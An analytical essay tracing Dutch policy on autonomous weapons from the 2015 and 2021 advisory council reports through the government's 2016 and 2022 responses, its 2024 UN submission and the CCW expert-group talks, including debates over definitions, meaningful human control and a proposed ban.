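All these objections also apply to a ban on development. The lack of support should count even more heavily against a ban, since a government that refuses to suspend development for a few years is unlikely to renounce it permanently. The councils themselves thought growing rivalry between states had made an international consensus less likely.

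The councils may have seen the ban as a statement of existing law, which the Netherlands could defend whether or not other states agreed, and the moratorium as a political measure that is pointless without their agreement. This explanation is more plausible than one based on the ban's narrower scope. The ban would cover only fully autonomous weapons, while some supporters of a moratorium might also want to include semi-autonomous ones, but the councils could have supported a moratorium limited in the same way. The government accepted the recommendation for a ban in June 2022.

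### Weapons that target people

The ICRC had changed its position too. In April 2015 it called for neither a ban nor a moratorium. By May 2021 it wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and the use of autonomous weapons against people. ICRC (2021) stressed that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

The AIV and CAVV disagreed about weapons that target people. They would allow semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal force against combatants, and against civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, as long as people had meaningful control. They reasoned that in some situations the risk to other civilians would be minimal. They gave no example, but the demilitarised zone in Korea, which is closed to civilians, would fit.

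Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. The ICRC (2026) calls a weapon autonomous only if it selects and engages targets by itself after activation. Its proposal would therefore not stop the crew of a Reaper, which the councils call semi-autonomous, from firing at enemy soldiers. The two sides still disagree about weapons that find and attack people by themselves.

For those weapons, the councils' reason is incomplete, because humanitarian law also protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered, and keeping civilians out of the area does not help these soldiers. In 2015 the councils wrote that no weapon would be able to distinguish such soldiers from active fighters in the foreseeable future. The Korean sentry gun can recognise raised arms, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them.

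A person who watches an autonomous gun and has time to stop it might exercise meaningful human control. The councils' own criteria call for more human control when the target is a person, and for operators who can intervene. If the Netherlands applied these criteria strictly, its position would differ from the ICRC's mainly on closely supervised weapons. The ICRC has the better argument about unsupervised weapons, and its rule is easier to apply because a reviewer only has to establish whether the weapon selects people as targets.

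Neither view is generally accepted. According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the ICRC strongly opposes the use of AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that these weapons are safer.

### Regulation and investment

In their second report, subtitled *The importance of regulation and investment*, the councils recommended stricter rules for semi-autonomous weapons, but they also wanted the Netherlands to develop, buy and use more of them.

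The councils had military reasons for this. A hypersonic missile arrives too fast for a person to react, so a defence against it has to be largely automatic. Other countries were also spending heavily. The councils estimated that American investment had risen from 3.3 billion euros in 2010 to about 14 billion in 2021, and reported that Russia wanted a third of its combat power to be semi-autonomous by 2030. Turkish drones had given Azerbaijan a decisive advantage over Armenia in 2020, and states had struggled to detect the drones that Islamic State used in 2017. The councils feared that the Dutch armed forces would fall behind if the government worked only on rules.

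They therefore recommended more money for artificial intelligence, robotics and quantum computing, and joint development with allies. They wanted export controls and investment screening to keep European technology from improving Chinese and Russian weapons. They also wanted the government to supervise the spending and limit development to weapons that can remain under human control.

Other governments can use the same reasoning, and if each invests because its rivals do, the competition that worried the councils will intensify. The councils recognised that the rapid spread of these weapons without proper international rules increases the risk of violent escalation. Investment can also easily come years before regulation, because the Netherlands can increase its own spending whenever parliament agrees, while a CCW protocol needs the consent of the states it is meant to restrain.

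### The forecasts of 2015 after ten years

The councils rejected a moratorium partly because of predictions, most of them for a period that ended in October 2025. They expected that no weapon would be able to apply humanitarian law by itself in most situations. They thought autonomous weapons were highly unlikely to substantially replace people on the battlefield, and that weapons that made their own rules were decades away.

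The first of these predictions has held up. Reports of AI-guided weapons in Ukraine describe machines that navigate and recognise objects but do not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The clearest case came nine months after the period ended. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone was trying to reach a petrol station when it crashed into a wall. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia lets the AI choose the final target. Both articles summarise the same *New York Times* investigation, which drew on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who had examined the wreckage, so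 they do not confirm each other.

The wreckage also supports the councils' point about dual-use technology. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, with object-recognition code that they could still read. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets. It would have been very hard to keep such a component out of weapons. But the case supports PAX's warning that the councils were paying too little attention to proliferation.

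Ruberry calls the drone fully autonomous, but the councils probably would not have. The Insider reports that operators first directed the drone and that its software contained instructions about what to look for. In 2015 the councils would have called it autonomous if nobody could break off the attack. Under the most likely reading of the second report, it would be semi-autonomous if it could not change its target criteria in flight, and the ban the councils recommended would then not cover it.

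The prediction of a limited role on the battlefield is harder to judge. In Ukraine, people still do the fighting and operate most of the weapons, but AI has spread quickly. In June 2025, a few months before the ten years were up, *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* (Коваленко, 2025) summarised a *Financial Times* report about Ukrainian drones that struck Russian targets without a pilot. This second-hand account is weak evidence of how common such attacks were. By October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) described growing use of AI drones and explained why jamming may become less effective against them.

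Much of this technology is terminal guidance, which steers a drone during the last part of its flight. If an operator has already chosen the target, the drone resembles a homing missile and is not autonomous under the 2015 definition. It may be autonomous if the software chooses the target. News reports do not always make this distinction, so the number of attacks with "AI drones" is a poor measure of how many autonomous weapons are in use.

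The councils' prediction that autonomous weapons would play a limited role has held up better than their reasons for it. The councils had in mind conflicts in which fighters hide among civilians and armies try to win over the local population. They did not foresee a long war between two regular armies that constantly jam each other's drones. In such a war, autonomous weapons have a great advantage because they can work without communications. The councils had listed this advantage in the same chapter but gave it no weight in their forecast.

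The councils also assumed that autonomous weapons would keep doing the kinds of tasks they did in 2015, mostly against missiles, aircraft, ships and vehicles in simple surroundings. In March 2026 the ICRC warned of a trend towards loosening the limits on where such weapons may be used and against what. The councils correctly expected swarms of small drones within the decade. In 2021 they reported that Israel had already used AI-controlled swarms in Gaza.

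The councils expected self-learning weapons to take at least a few decades, so it is too early to test that prediction. None of the reports from Ukraine shows that a drone has rewritten its own target criteria during a mission. But the technical assumptions behind the prediction are out of date. In 2015 the councils wrote that computers had trouble interpreting sounds and images, and by 2026 a small commercial computer could recognise objects on board a drone. Armed forces may still avoid weapons that change their own criteria because they want to know what their weapons will attack, but governments can reverse that choice much faster than the councils' timetable suggests.

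## What the Dutch government adopted, 2016 to 2022

The Dutch government accepted all eleven recommendations in the first report, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the idea that people can exercise control in the wider loop. It accepted most of the ten in the second report, including the call for a ban, but refused to commit to a definition of meaningful human control. In 2016 it considered the existing legal rules sufficient, but by 2022 it wanted states to spell them out in more detail and prohibit some weapons explicitly.

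### The response of March 2016

Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert sent parliament their response to the first report on 4 March 2016. They supported the definition and the councils' concept of meaningful human control, and agreed that neither required new rules. They pointed out that people remain in the wider loop even though nobody can stop the attack.

The councils recommended that weapons be tested in realistic conditions, that designers take responsibility into account, and that commanders be taught ethics. The ministers replied that the armed forces already worked this way. They promised to propose an interpretative guide to the existing law at the next CCW meeting. They also promised that whenever they informed parliament about buying a weapon with autonomous functions, they would state that the Dutch review committee, the AIRCW, had checked it against international law. The ministers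 agreed that autonomous weapons could have a place in the Dutch armed forces, and added that the forces must be able to defend themselves against opponents who use them.

The ministers were firmer than the councils on fully autonomous weapons in the 2015 sense. The councils had doubted that any state would want to build a weapon that runs the whole targeting process. The ministers rejected the development and use of such weapons in advance, on the grounds that the weapons could not comply with international law. But they did not want an international moratorium, which the opposition member Rik Grashoff had proposed in a motion in November 2015. They adopted the councils' argument that a moratorium was not feasible and wrote that the ICRC agreed. They had to correct the claim about the ICRC in May, after the Netherlands Red Cross told them that the ICRC had not commented on feasibility and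 had only said that it was not calling for a moratorium at that time.

The response made meaningful human control sound easier to achieve than the report had. According to the ministers, the councils held that humans have meaningful control if a weapon is deployed through the targeting process, because people then make informed choices. But the councils had also required that people know enough about the target, the weapon and the context, which following the process does not guarantee. Staff could go through all six phases and still send the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example over a harbour town.

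The ministers also used the letter to answer *Mind the Gap*, the Human Rights Watch report on accountability. They agreed with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons must always be under human control, but the two defined "fully autonomous" differently. Human Rights Watch used the term for every out-of-the-loop weapon, and also for supervised weapons whose supervision is too limited to matter. The ministers used it only for weapons that leave people no role in the wider loop. The Harpy, which searches for radars by itself, was therefore among the weapons Human Rights Watch wanted to ban, but not among those the government rejected.

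### PAX's criticism

PAX had sent the ministers its objections to the councils' report in November 2015 and was surprised that the ministers adopted the report without reservation. Its reply of April 2016, *Killer robots*, has a Dutch subtitle meaning "the cabinet does not see the problem". PAX objected that the government lacked urgency, used a definition so broad that it was meaningless, ignored the danger of proliferation, trusted weapon reviews too much and neglected the ethical problems.

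Most of this repeated what PAX had written about the report itself. The new part was about the limits that people set before launch, which the government's idea of control depends on. PAX asked who would decide how wide these limits could be. It asked whether a weapon could search one street, one district, a city or a whole country, whether its targets could be everyone in uniform or all men over 16, and whether it could keep searching for an hour, a day or a month. Neither the ministers' letter nor the definition contained an answer.

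PAX also described how a lawful attack can become unlawful after launch. An enemy tank may drive into a populated area, refugees may move towards the target, or the enemy troops may surrender. PAX concluded that setting limits in advance can never be enough, whether legally, operationally or morally. That is too strong as a legal claim, since little may change during a short mission over an empty stretch of sea. The claim is more convincing for fighting on land, where all of PAX's examples take place.

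The complaint about breadth fits the government's idea of control better than its definition of an autonomous weapon. The idea of control is broad because almost any use of a weapon involves people somewhere in the wider loop. The definition of an autonomous weapon is narrower than most others because of the abort condition, under which a weapon is autonomous only if nobody can stop its attack. PAX did not distinguish between the two when it made the complaint, and neither did some members of parliament who repeated it.

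### Questions from parliament

PAX had urged parliament to question the response, and five parties did so on 22 April. The ministers answered on 30 May in a document published as the *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Even Koenders's own Labour Party asked whether control in the wider loop was sufficient. The green party GroenLinks wanted at least a human on the loop, able to intervene during an attack.

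The ministers gave their clearest account of the policy to the Socialist Party. They said that the critical phase, in which the weapon selects and attacks its targets, can in principle be autonomous if people have enough control before and after it and the use of the weapon is lawful. They added that, with the technology of the time, armed forces could lawfully use such a weapon in very few situations. This was more cautious than the position in March. The reference to control after the attack adds little, because an assessment showing that the munition hit the wrong ship can help prevent a second mistake but gives nobody control over the first.

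The liberal party D66 asked whether people should always be able to intervene once a weapon is in use. The ministers said no, because under their definition a person can no longer intervene at that point. This is a poor argument, because defining a kind of weapon does not show that using it is acceptable. The ministers gave the Socialist Party a better reason when they said that a commander who thinks circumstances may change during the mission can decide not to use the weapon. When the same party asked for an example showing where meaningful human control ends, they replied that every situation is different and that they could not draw an exact line.

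GroenLinks asked about weapons that attack several times. The ministers answered that there must be meaningful human control over each attack, and that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from several attacks by several weapons. They did not say whether a commander could exercise this control over all the attacks with a single decision before launch. If one decision is enough, the requirement changes little, but if each attack needs its own, a weapon that moves from one target to the next by itself would not meet it.

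The Labour Party had noted that some existing weapons already select targets automatically. The ministers confirmed that some existing weapons met the definition and said this was deliberate, because studying how people control current weapons helps to establish what future ones will need. In another answer, they wrote that the Netherlands had no experience of testing such weapons, since it did not own any and had no plans to. They said the Dutch Goalkeeper and Patriot systems could operate "very autonomously", but crews supervise these systems, so the abort condition excludes them from the definition. The government could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons while accepting that such weapons existed. The ministers also described the ICRC's definition as comparable to theirs, although it has no abort condition and would include a Goalkeeper in automatic mode.

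The Socialist Party raised PAX's point that landmines and cluster munitions had passed national reviews. The ministers agreed, but explained that these weapons were not yet prohibited when they were reviewed, and that states later banned them mainly because some countries often used them in ways that others considered unlawful. A review establishes whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, not whether they will. Dutch reviewers can attach conditions to their approval, such as rules for the weapon's use, but these bind only the Dutch forces. The reviews had therefore not necessarily gone wrong, but the ministers' explanation also supports PAX's argument, because a weapon can pass a proper review and still cause the kind of harm that leads states to ban it.

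On the moratorium, GroenLinks pointed out that states had banned chemical weapons even though these also depend on technology with civilian uses. The ministers replied that chemical weapons require particular substances and equipment from a few industries, while autonomy depends largely on software, which is harder to control and which carmakers, hospitals and banks also use. They did not want a moratorium in the following five years, but reserved the right to change their position if developments in the technology or the international discussion justified it.

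In the same answer they wrote that "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, did not exist yet. They had just acknowledged that some existing weapons met their definition of an autonomous weapon, so they must have meant something more advanced by LAWS, presumably fully autonomous weapons. Six years later, their successors criticised the councils for using the term in that way.

### The definition as a national position

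The councils had advised the government to seek international agreement on the definition as soon as possible. In December 2016 the CCW states decided to set up the formal expert group that the Netherlands had wanted. The ministers had told parliament that the group should discuss the subject but not negotiate restrictions, because they feared that starting from restrictions would harm the discussion about human control. They named twelve countries, including Mexico, Pakistan and Egypt, that already considered additional restrictions necessary.

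The group met for the first time in November 2017. The Netherlands submitted the group's second working paper, on new technologies relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In it, the Dutch government used, word for word, the English version of the councils' definition from the first chapter of their report. ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025) describes this as a proposal for a working definition.

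The definition had therefore become the position of the Dutch state, and Taddeo and Blanchard later treated it as such when they compared governments' definitions. But the ministers had told parliament in 2016 that they called it a "working definition" because they realised it might not be the final version.

The Netherlands also submitted a paper with Switzerland on how states review new weapons. In a later statement to the expert group, the Dutch government referred to this paper, again promoted Article 36 reviews, and maintained that the existing legal framework was sufficient.

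Outside the Netherlands, the wider loop attracted more attention than the definition. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* divides an attack into defining, selecting and engaging a target. Under the Dutch approach, people define the target and the machine selects and engages it, which the article calls "two-thirds autonomy". The operator would have neither a "Confirm" nor an "Abort" button. According to the article, others regard this "set and forget" approach as falling outside meaningful human control. PAX and GroenLinks had made much the same objection in 2016.

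### Koopmans and Belhaj

Members of parliament returned to the subject before the councils did. Sven Koopmans proposed a motion in 2019, and Salima Belhaj of D66 submitted a policy paper in 2021 asking the house to decide on a set of proposals. The councils later criticised the motion and the paper for blurring the councils' two categories.

In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen*, Belhaj discussed many of the same topics as the councils, including the definition of a (fully) autonomous weapon, meaningful human control and humanitarian law. She also discussed developments in the technology industry, the risks of algorithms and how armed forces develop targets.

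The Dutch government replied in July 2021 that its position still rested largely on the 2015 advice. It promised to evaluate that position, and revise it where necessary, once the councils had finished their second report. Until then, it said, people always had to be in the wider loop, both in the critical processes of selecting targets and deploying the weapon and in the wider targeting process. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the government's own definition, under which the weapon selects its targets without human intervention. If people had to take part in selecting each target, the Harpy would be unacceptable. The government probably meant only that people choose the *type* of target beforehand, but it did not make this clear.

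It also did not say what it thought of Belhaj's individual proposals. When the Tweede Kamer debated them after the second report came out, one member pointed this out and asked the minister whether he could now give his opinion.

It is hard to tell how much Koopmans and Belhaj influenced the government's later change of position. They kept the question of new rules on the agenda while ministers still considered existing law adequate. But the government said it would wait for the councils, and when it changed its position, it followed the councils' recommendations and used their categories.

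### A ban accepted in full, with conditions

The response to the second report came on 17 June 2022 from two new ministers, Wopke Hoekstra at foreign affairs and Kajsa Ollongren at defence. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) described it as the new basis for Dutch policy on autonomous weapons. They began by sorting countries into four groups:

1. Countries that consider existing law adequate and want no further measures.
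2. Countries that want to clarify existing law but will not (yet) commit themselves to a ban or to obligations.
3. Countries that want to prohibit some weapons, such as fully autonomous ones, and regulate the rest.
4. Countries that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and impose far-reaching obligations for the others.

The Netherlands had long been in the second group, the ministers wrote. By accepting the councils' advice, they moved it to the third.

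The Dutch government adopted "in full" the recommendation to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but added several conditions. The first was that the ban be worded carefully, because one that was too broad could include the Goalkeeper and Patriot systems, which the government considered vital to national security, and one that was too narrow might have no practical effect.

The Goalkeeper and Patriot would be safe from a ban under either of the councils' reports, because their operators can intervene. The ministers' concern makes more sense in an international negotiation, where other governments may propose definitions that include supervised weapons. The abort condition in the 2015 definition would have protected both systems, yet the ministers did not mention that definition in their letter. They may have seen that the definition could also make a ban too narrow, since manufacturers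 could escape the ban by adding a radio link.

The ministers also thought it important that all states developing autonomous weapons join the ban. They did not make this a condition for Dutch support, but it suggests they would see less value in a treaty without the major military powers.

Finally, the councils wanted the Dutch armed forces and their allies to be able to research fully autonomous weapons that opponents might use. They would need this research to design defences. But the councils wanted the ban to cover development as well as use, and development can be hard to distinguish from research. Taking apart a captured drone to study its software is plainly research, but building a working copy to test a defence against it is less clear. A government that wanted to evade the ban could describe its weapons programme as defensive research, so a treaty would have to specify what such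 research may include.

The ministers drew their own line between permitted and prohibited weapons. They wanted an explicit ban on weapons that states cannot develop and use in accordance with existing international law. This distinction avoids the councils' confusing use of "fully autonomous", but it does not help anyone recognise a prohibited weapon. Every government can agree to ban weapons that are already unlawful and still maintain that its own are lawful.

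The councils had written that the term LAWS refers internationally to a fully autonomous weapon used for lethal purposes. In a footnote, the ministers replied that it does not necessarily mean this in the international discussion. They were right, because states had been meeting under that name for years without agreeing on what it covered. But the government had used the term in the councils' narrower sense when it told parliament in 2016 that such weapons did not exist.

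### Control as a way to preserve judgement

The ministers discussed two recommendations together: that the Netherlands take a more active part in developing international rules for semi-autonomous weapons (in the 2021 sense), and that it keep meaningful human control as the basis for those rules. They adopted both. (The English letter calls these weapons "partially autonomous", a more literal translation of the Dutch *gedeeltelijk autonoom*.)

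The Dutch government did not adopt a specific definition of meaningful human control. It argued that the necessary degree of control depends on the situation and that a definition would oversimplify the debate. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile on the open sea needs different limits from soldiers in a chaotic battle in a densely populated area. But the government considered the councils' criteria, such as the type of target, the duration and the area, a good basis for regulation.

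The argument about context is weaker than it looks, since the councils' three components of 2015 already allow for different situations by making how much a commander needs to know depend on the attack. In 2016 the government had supported the councils' concept of meaningful human control and called for international agreement on it as soon as possible. A more likely reason for the change is diplomatic. The ministers noted that states did not agree on the term and that some preferred "appropriate human control" or "human judgment". Without committing to one definition, a government can compromise more easily but has less to propose.

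The ministers said the main aim of a ban was to preserve human judgement in the deployment of autonomous weapons. In 2015 the AIV and CAVV had preferred "control" to "judgment" because they thought a person could exercise judgement without having control. By 2022, however, the ministers could attribute to the councils the view that meaningful human control is in practice about the role of human judgement. They explained that humanitarian law places the duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. These people must judge, for instance, whether someone is entitled to special protection, and they need control over the weapon to do so.

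On this account, control is a means of preserving human judgement. This is a sensible connection, and it had a practical advantage because the CCW states had already agreed on the need to preserve that judgement. The risk is that other governments will agree to preserve judgement without accepting that this requires control. The Dutch term is *oordeelsvermogen*, which means the *ability* to judge. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target still has this ability, but may be unable to use it. The ministers partly guarded against this risk by insisting that control is necessary and by asking for testing, education and training in advance. But they defined neither control nor judgement, so they left open how anyone could establish that a weapon gives people too little of either.

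The letter does not mention the "wider loop", which had been central to the government's policy since 2016, but it keeps the idea that control can come well before an attack. The ministers wrote that people can build human control into various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and that companies and research institutes can take part during development.

### Weapon reviews

The recommendation on Article 36 reviews was the only one the ministers explicitly adopted in part. The councils wanted the Netherlands to urge other states to put the duty to review new weapons into national law, and to press for mandatory publication of the results.

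The ministers were willing to keep encouraging other countries to set up review procedures, to make them transparent and to share the results where possible. But they rejected mandatory full disclosure because it could endanger state security and commercial confidentiality. They also thought each state should decide whether to legislate, since a stricter demand might discourage countries that had no procedure yet.

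This concern is reasonable, because a country without a law may still carry out good reviews. The objection to publication is weaker, because the Dutch committee already publishes its advice with the sensitive parts left out, and the ministers could have proposed the same rule for other countries. Without some publication, outsiders cannot tell whether a government has seriously examined how much control people have over a weapon.

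The ministers promised to explore a legal basis for the AIRCW. They rejected the councils' suggestion that the committee also coordinate consultations between the government, companies and research institutes, because they thought this would obscure its task of carrying out legal reviews. They did not raise another objection, that the committee would have had to judge weapons after helping to organise the talks about developing them.

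### Investment, explainable AI and the next update

The other recommendations were easier for the government to accept because many supported what it was already doing. The ministers agreed to follow developments in autonomous weapons closely and to keep experimenting with them. They largely accepted the advice to develop semi-autonomous weapons with allies, but did not want to depend entirely on another power, even an ally, for certain technologies and systems.

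The ministers noted that the European Defence Fund does not pay for joint development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no scope for meaningful human control in attacks on people. For exports, they relied on existing European rules, which require a licence for certain technology whatever its level of autonomy. They also mentioned a bill to screen investments in sensitive technology. They supported common technical standards within NATO, so that allied forces can work together, and announced an international conference on the military use of AI.

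The ministers accepted the recommendation on explainable AI with few reservations. The mathematical models in semi-autonomous weapons, and the data behind them, had to be traceable and explainable "at all times", and it had to be clear who was responsible for what. The defence ministry was developing guidelines for documenting how algorithms work and the choices they make. It wanted auditors to be able to test the algorithms, and commercial products would have to meet the same requirements. This was the most demanding technical commitment in the letter. The ministers did not say whether the armed forces would reject a neural network that outperforms the alternatives but that nobody can fully explain.

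The councils also wanted agreements with companies and scientists on how to check important legal and ethical criteria during design. The ministers endorsed this and reported that the Netherlands Defence Academy was working on a system for verification, validation and accreditation. They promised only to explore the options on strict liability for states.

Lastly, they agreed to request another update of the advice "at a future milestone" rather than after a fixed period. In 2016 the government had promised to revisit the first report after five years, which PAX had considered too slow.

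The table compares the two responses. "Qualified" means that the government accepted a proposal in part or with conditions.

| Subject | Response of 2016 | Response of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon | Adopted as a working definition | Not mentioned |
| Control in the wider loop | Adopted | Not mentioned by name; control throughout the life cycle accepted |
| Meaningful human control | Adopted, with the councils' description of it | Qualified: adopted as the basis for regulation, but without a specific definition |
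| More detailed international rules | Considered unnecessary, apart from a guide to existing law | Adopted |
| Moratorium on fully autonomous weapons | Declined, as the councils advised | Not mentioned |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Not proposed by the councils; the government rejected such weapons for itself | Adopted "in full", but with room for research and a warning about its scope |
| Promotion of Article 36 reviews abroad | Adopted | Adopted |
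| National legislation on reviews | Not proposed | Qualified: other states may choose their own method; a legal basis for the AIRCW to be explored |
| Publication of review results | Adopted as a call for more transparency | Mandatory full disclosure declined |
| Coordinating role for the AIRCW | Not proposed | Declined |
| Joint development, export control and investment screening | Not proposed | Largely adopted |
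| Common standards within NATO | Not proposed | Adopted |
| Explainable AI | Not proposed | Adopted |
| Agreements with companies and scientists | Responsible design adopted as existing policy | Adopted |
| Strict liability for states | Not proposed | To be explored |
| Later update of the advice | Adopted, after five years | Adopted, without a date |

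## The Dutch position in international talks since 2022

The Netherlands now uses little of the councils' 2015 wording in international talks. In April 2024 the government sent the United Nations a new description of an autonomous weapon, which retains very little about the human decision to deploy and drops the condition that nobody can stop the attack. It also describes human control as part of the weapon's life cycle and does not mention the targeting process. From 2024 to 2026 a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the CCW expert group, which agreed on its own description that differs even more from the councils' definition.

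### The submission of April 2024

The UN Secretary-General asked states for their views on autonomous weapons under a General Assembly resolution and summarised the replies in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The Dutch reply, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*, names the 2022 response as the basis of Dutch policy. The ministers had not defined an autonomous weapon in that response, but the submission defines it as a weapon system that, "after being activated", can select a target and apply force against it without further human intervention.

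The phrase "after being activated" is weaker than the 2015 deployment condition, which required a human decision. A commander usually activates a weapon, but another machine could too. Under the new wording, a munition that a surveillance network activates without a human decision is an autonomous weapon. In 2015, the councils would have called that munition fully autonomous if the network had also chosen the objective.

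The 2024 description drops the abort condition. A broken radio link can therefore no longer turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one, and manufacturers could no longer escape a ban by adding a link. The change also affects the status of weapons the Netherlands owns. In 2016 ministers told parliament that the Dutch armed forces had no autonomous weapons, which was correct as long as supervised systems did not count. Under the 2024 description, the Goalkeeper and the Patriot are autonomous weapons, because they can select and attack targets in automatic mode once a crew has switched them on.

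The government added that a weapon is still autonomous if the human input it needs after activation is "merely nominal". That covers an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on, and perhaps also an officer who approves a proposal without reading it after dozens of others on the same shift. The councils had treated such cases as failures of control that did not affect whether a weapon was autonomous. The addition makes sense, because otherwise a state could take a weapon out of the category by giving someone a button to press. However, it requires a reviewer to know how people use a weapon before classifying it, and the submission contains no test for when input becomes nominal.

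Such a broad description does little harm because the government did not use it to judge which weapons are acceptable. It wanted to define the subject first and make that judgment separately, as Taddeo and Blanchard had recommended.

### What the Netherlands would prohibit

In the submission, the government divided autonomous weapons by whether they can change the "task, assignment or goal" that people gave them, including the rules of engagement, without human approval. It considered weapons that can do this inherently unpredictable and outside a responsible chain of command. The submission does not use the terms "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous", which had caused much confusion in the second report.

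This largely confirms that in 2021 the councils were trying to single out weapons that change their own rules, rather than weapons whose attacks nobody can break off. The Harpy is permitted under this test. The line still differs slightly from that of a self-learning test. Suppose that, in flight, the radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples adjusts the features it uses to recognise a missile boat. Its task is still to find missile boats, but its target criteria have changed. The Dutch wording covers a munition that switches from missile boats to fuel depots much more clearly than it covers this one.

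The government listed three types of weapon that a treaty could prohibit:

- weapons designed to attack civilians or civilian objects
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering
- weapons designed so that a human cannot reasonably predict and control their effects in the circumstances of their use

The first two types are already unlawful. The third, which depends on what the person using the weapon can foresee, is the important one. It gives the ban a better foundation than the councils' argument that a machine cannot weigh proportionality. The government lists weapons that change their own task only as a possible example of this third type, and elsewhere in the submission it writes that they "could potentially" be subject to a ban. This wording is cautious, given that two years earlier the government had adopted "in full" the recommendation to ban fully autonomous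 weapons.

It was firmer about the form of the ban, stating that weapons that states cannot lawfully design, develop or use "must be explicitly prohibited through a legally binding instrument", preferably a new CCW protocol, and that other autonomous weapons need regulation. Diplomats call this combination the two-tier approach.

None of the three types concerns weapons that target people as such. On this point the government kept to the councils' position and did not follow the ICRC's call for a ban on such weapons.

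### Control without the word "meaningful"

The submission refers to "a certain level of human judgment and control" throughout different stages of the weapon's life cycle. It does not use the word "meaningful", which was part of the councils' central concept, or mention the wider loop. The government had already declined to define meaningful human control in 2022 because states disagreed about the term, so dropping it was a small further change. Others noticed the same shift in Geneva. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September 2026 subtitled "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

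The government has kept more of the substance of the councils' advice than of its terminology. It listed measures that could ensure enough control, including limits on the types and number of targets, on time and on area, as well as testing, legal reviews, training and an intuitive interface. Most of these come from the councils' two reports. The limit on the number of targets partly addresses a question GroenLinks asked in 2016 about weapons that attack several times.

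The government's suggestion that people maintain "situational awareness" over the area in which the weapon operates is harder to reconcile with the first report than the other measures. In 2015 the councils had rejected a stronger version of this demand from ICRAC. For the radar-hunting munition, the measure would mean that someone keeps watching the 1,200 square kilometres of sea after launch. That person might see a ferry change course towards the area, but could not stop the attack without a radio link. Situational awareness is therefore much more useful with a means of stopping the attack, which the Dutch list does not include.

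The Dutch position also omits strict liability, although the ministers promised in 2022 to include options for it in the Dutch contribution to the talks. In 2024 the government told the UN that states can be responsible for *unlawful* actions of their weapons. This is existing law, and it does not help the victim of a malfunction that nobody could foresee.

### Military AI as a separate track

In its 2024 submission, the government reported that the defence ministry was drafting additional internal policies on autonomous weapons. It also described the wider debate about military AI as complementary to the talks on these weapons. The Netherlands has been more visible in that wider debate. With South Korea, it submitted the first UN resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved on 6 November 2024 and the General Assembly adopted on 24 December. The Government of the Netherlands'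 *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) presents the resolution as a step towards better global agreements.

The questions behind the resolution include who is responsible when AI makes a mistake and whether anyone can trust it with life-and-death decisions. In its *National contribution to SG report* (2025), the Dutch government recognised the potential of military AI and committed itself to developing, deploying and using it responsibly. It took the same position in *UNGA 1C80*, a later statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, saying that the technology can protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands but do the opposite in the wrong ones.

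These principles are too broad for a commander to derive a time limit or a search area from them. An advantage of the separate track is that it can cover software that proposes targets but carries no weapon. Ekelhof had warned that debates about autonomous weapons overlook such software. There is a risk that participants in each forum will leave it to the other.

### A Dutch chair and a Dutch government

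In den Bosch represents the Netherlands at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and is also its ambassador-at-large for disarmament. As chair of the expert group, he had to find wording that every CCW state could accept. In 2023, the CCW states instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In his second session as chair, in 2024, he proposed a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of discussion.

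The two roles are easy to confuse. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, refers to the chair as "the Netherlands". The Dutch government also described the chair as its own, writing of "its role as Chair" in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Working Paper* (2024) for the annual CCW meeting that November. The paper supported the expert group and acknowledged the pressure for quick results, but it offered no definition and called for no ban. It also included none of the three features of the 2015 approach (the decision to deploy, the unstoppable attack and control across the targeting process). The government had been just as reserved a month earlier at the General Assembly, where the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C* spoke of steps to consider "the appropriate level of regulation". The tone differed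 from April's probably because the Dutch ambassador was trying to broker a compromise, which gave the government a reason not to press its own demands.

The chair's text is poor evidence of Dutch policy, as an episode from the last week of negotiations shows. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained a paragraph under which states would not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, but could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. This was close to what the Netherlands wanted, including the exception for research into defences that the councils had asked for.

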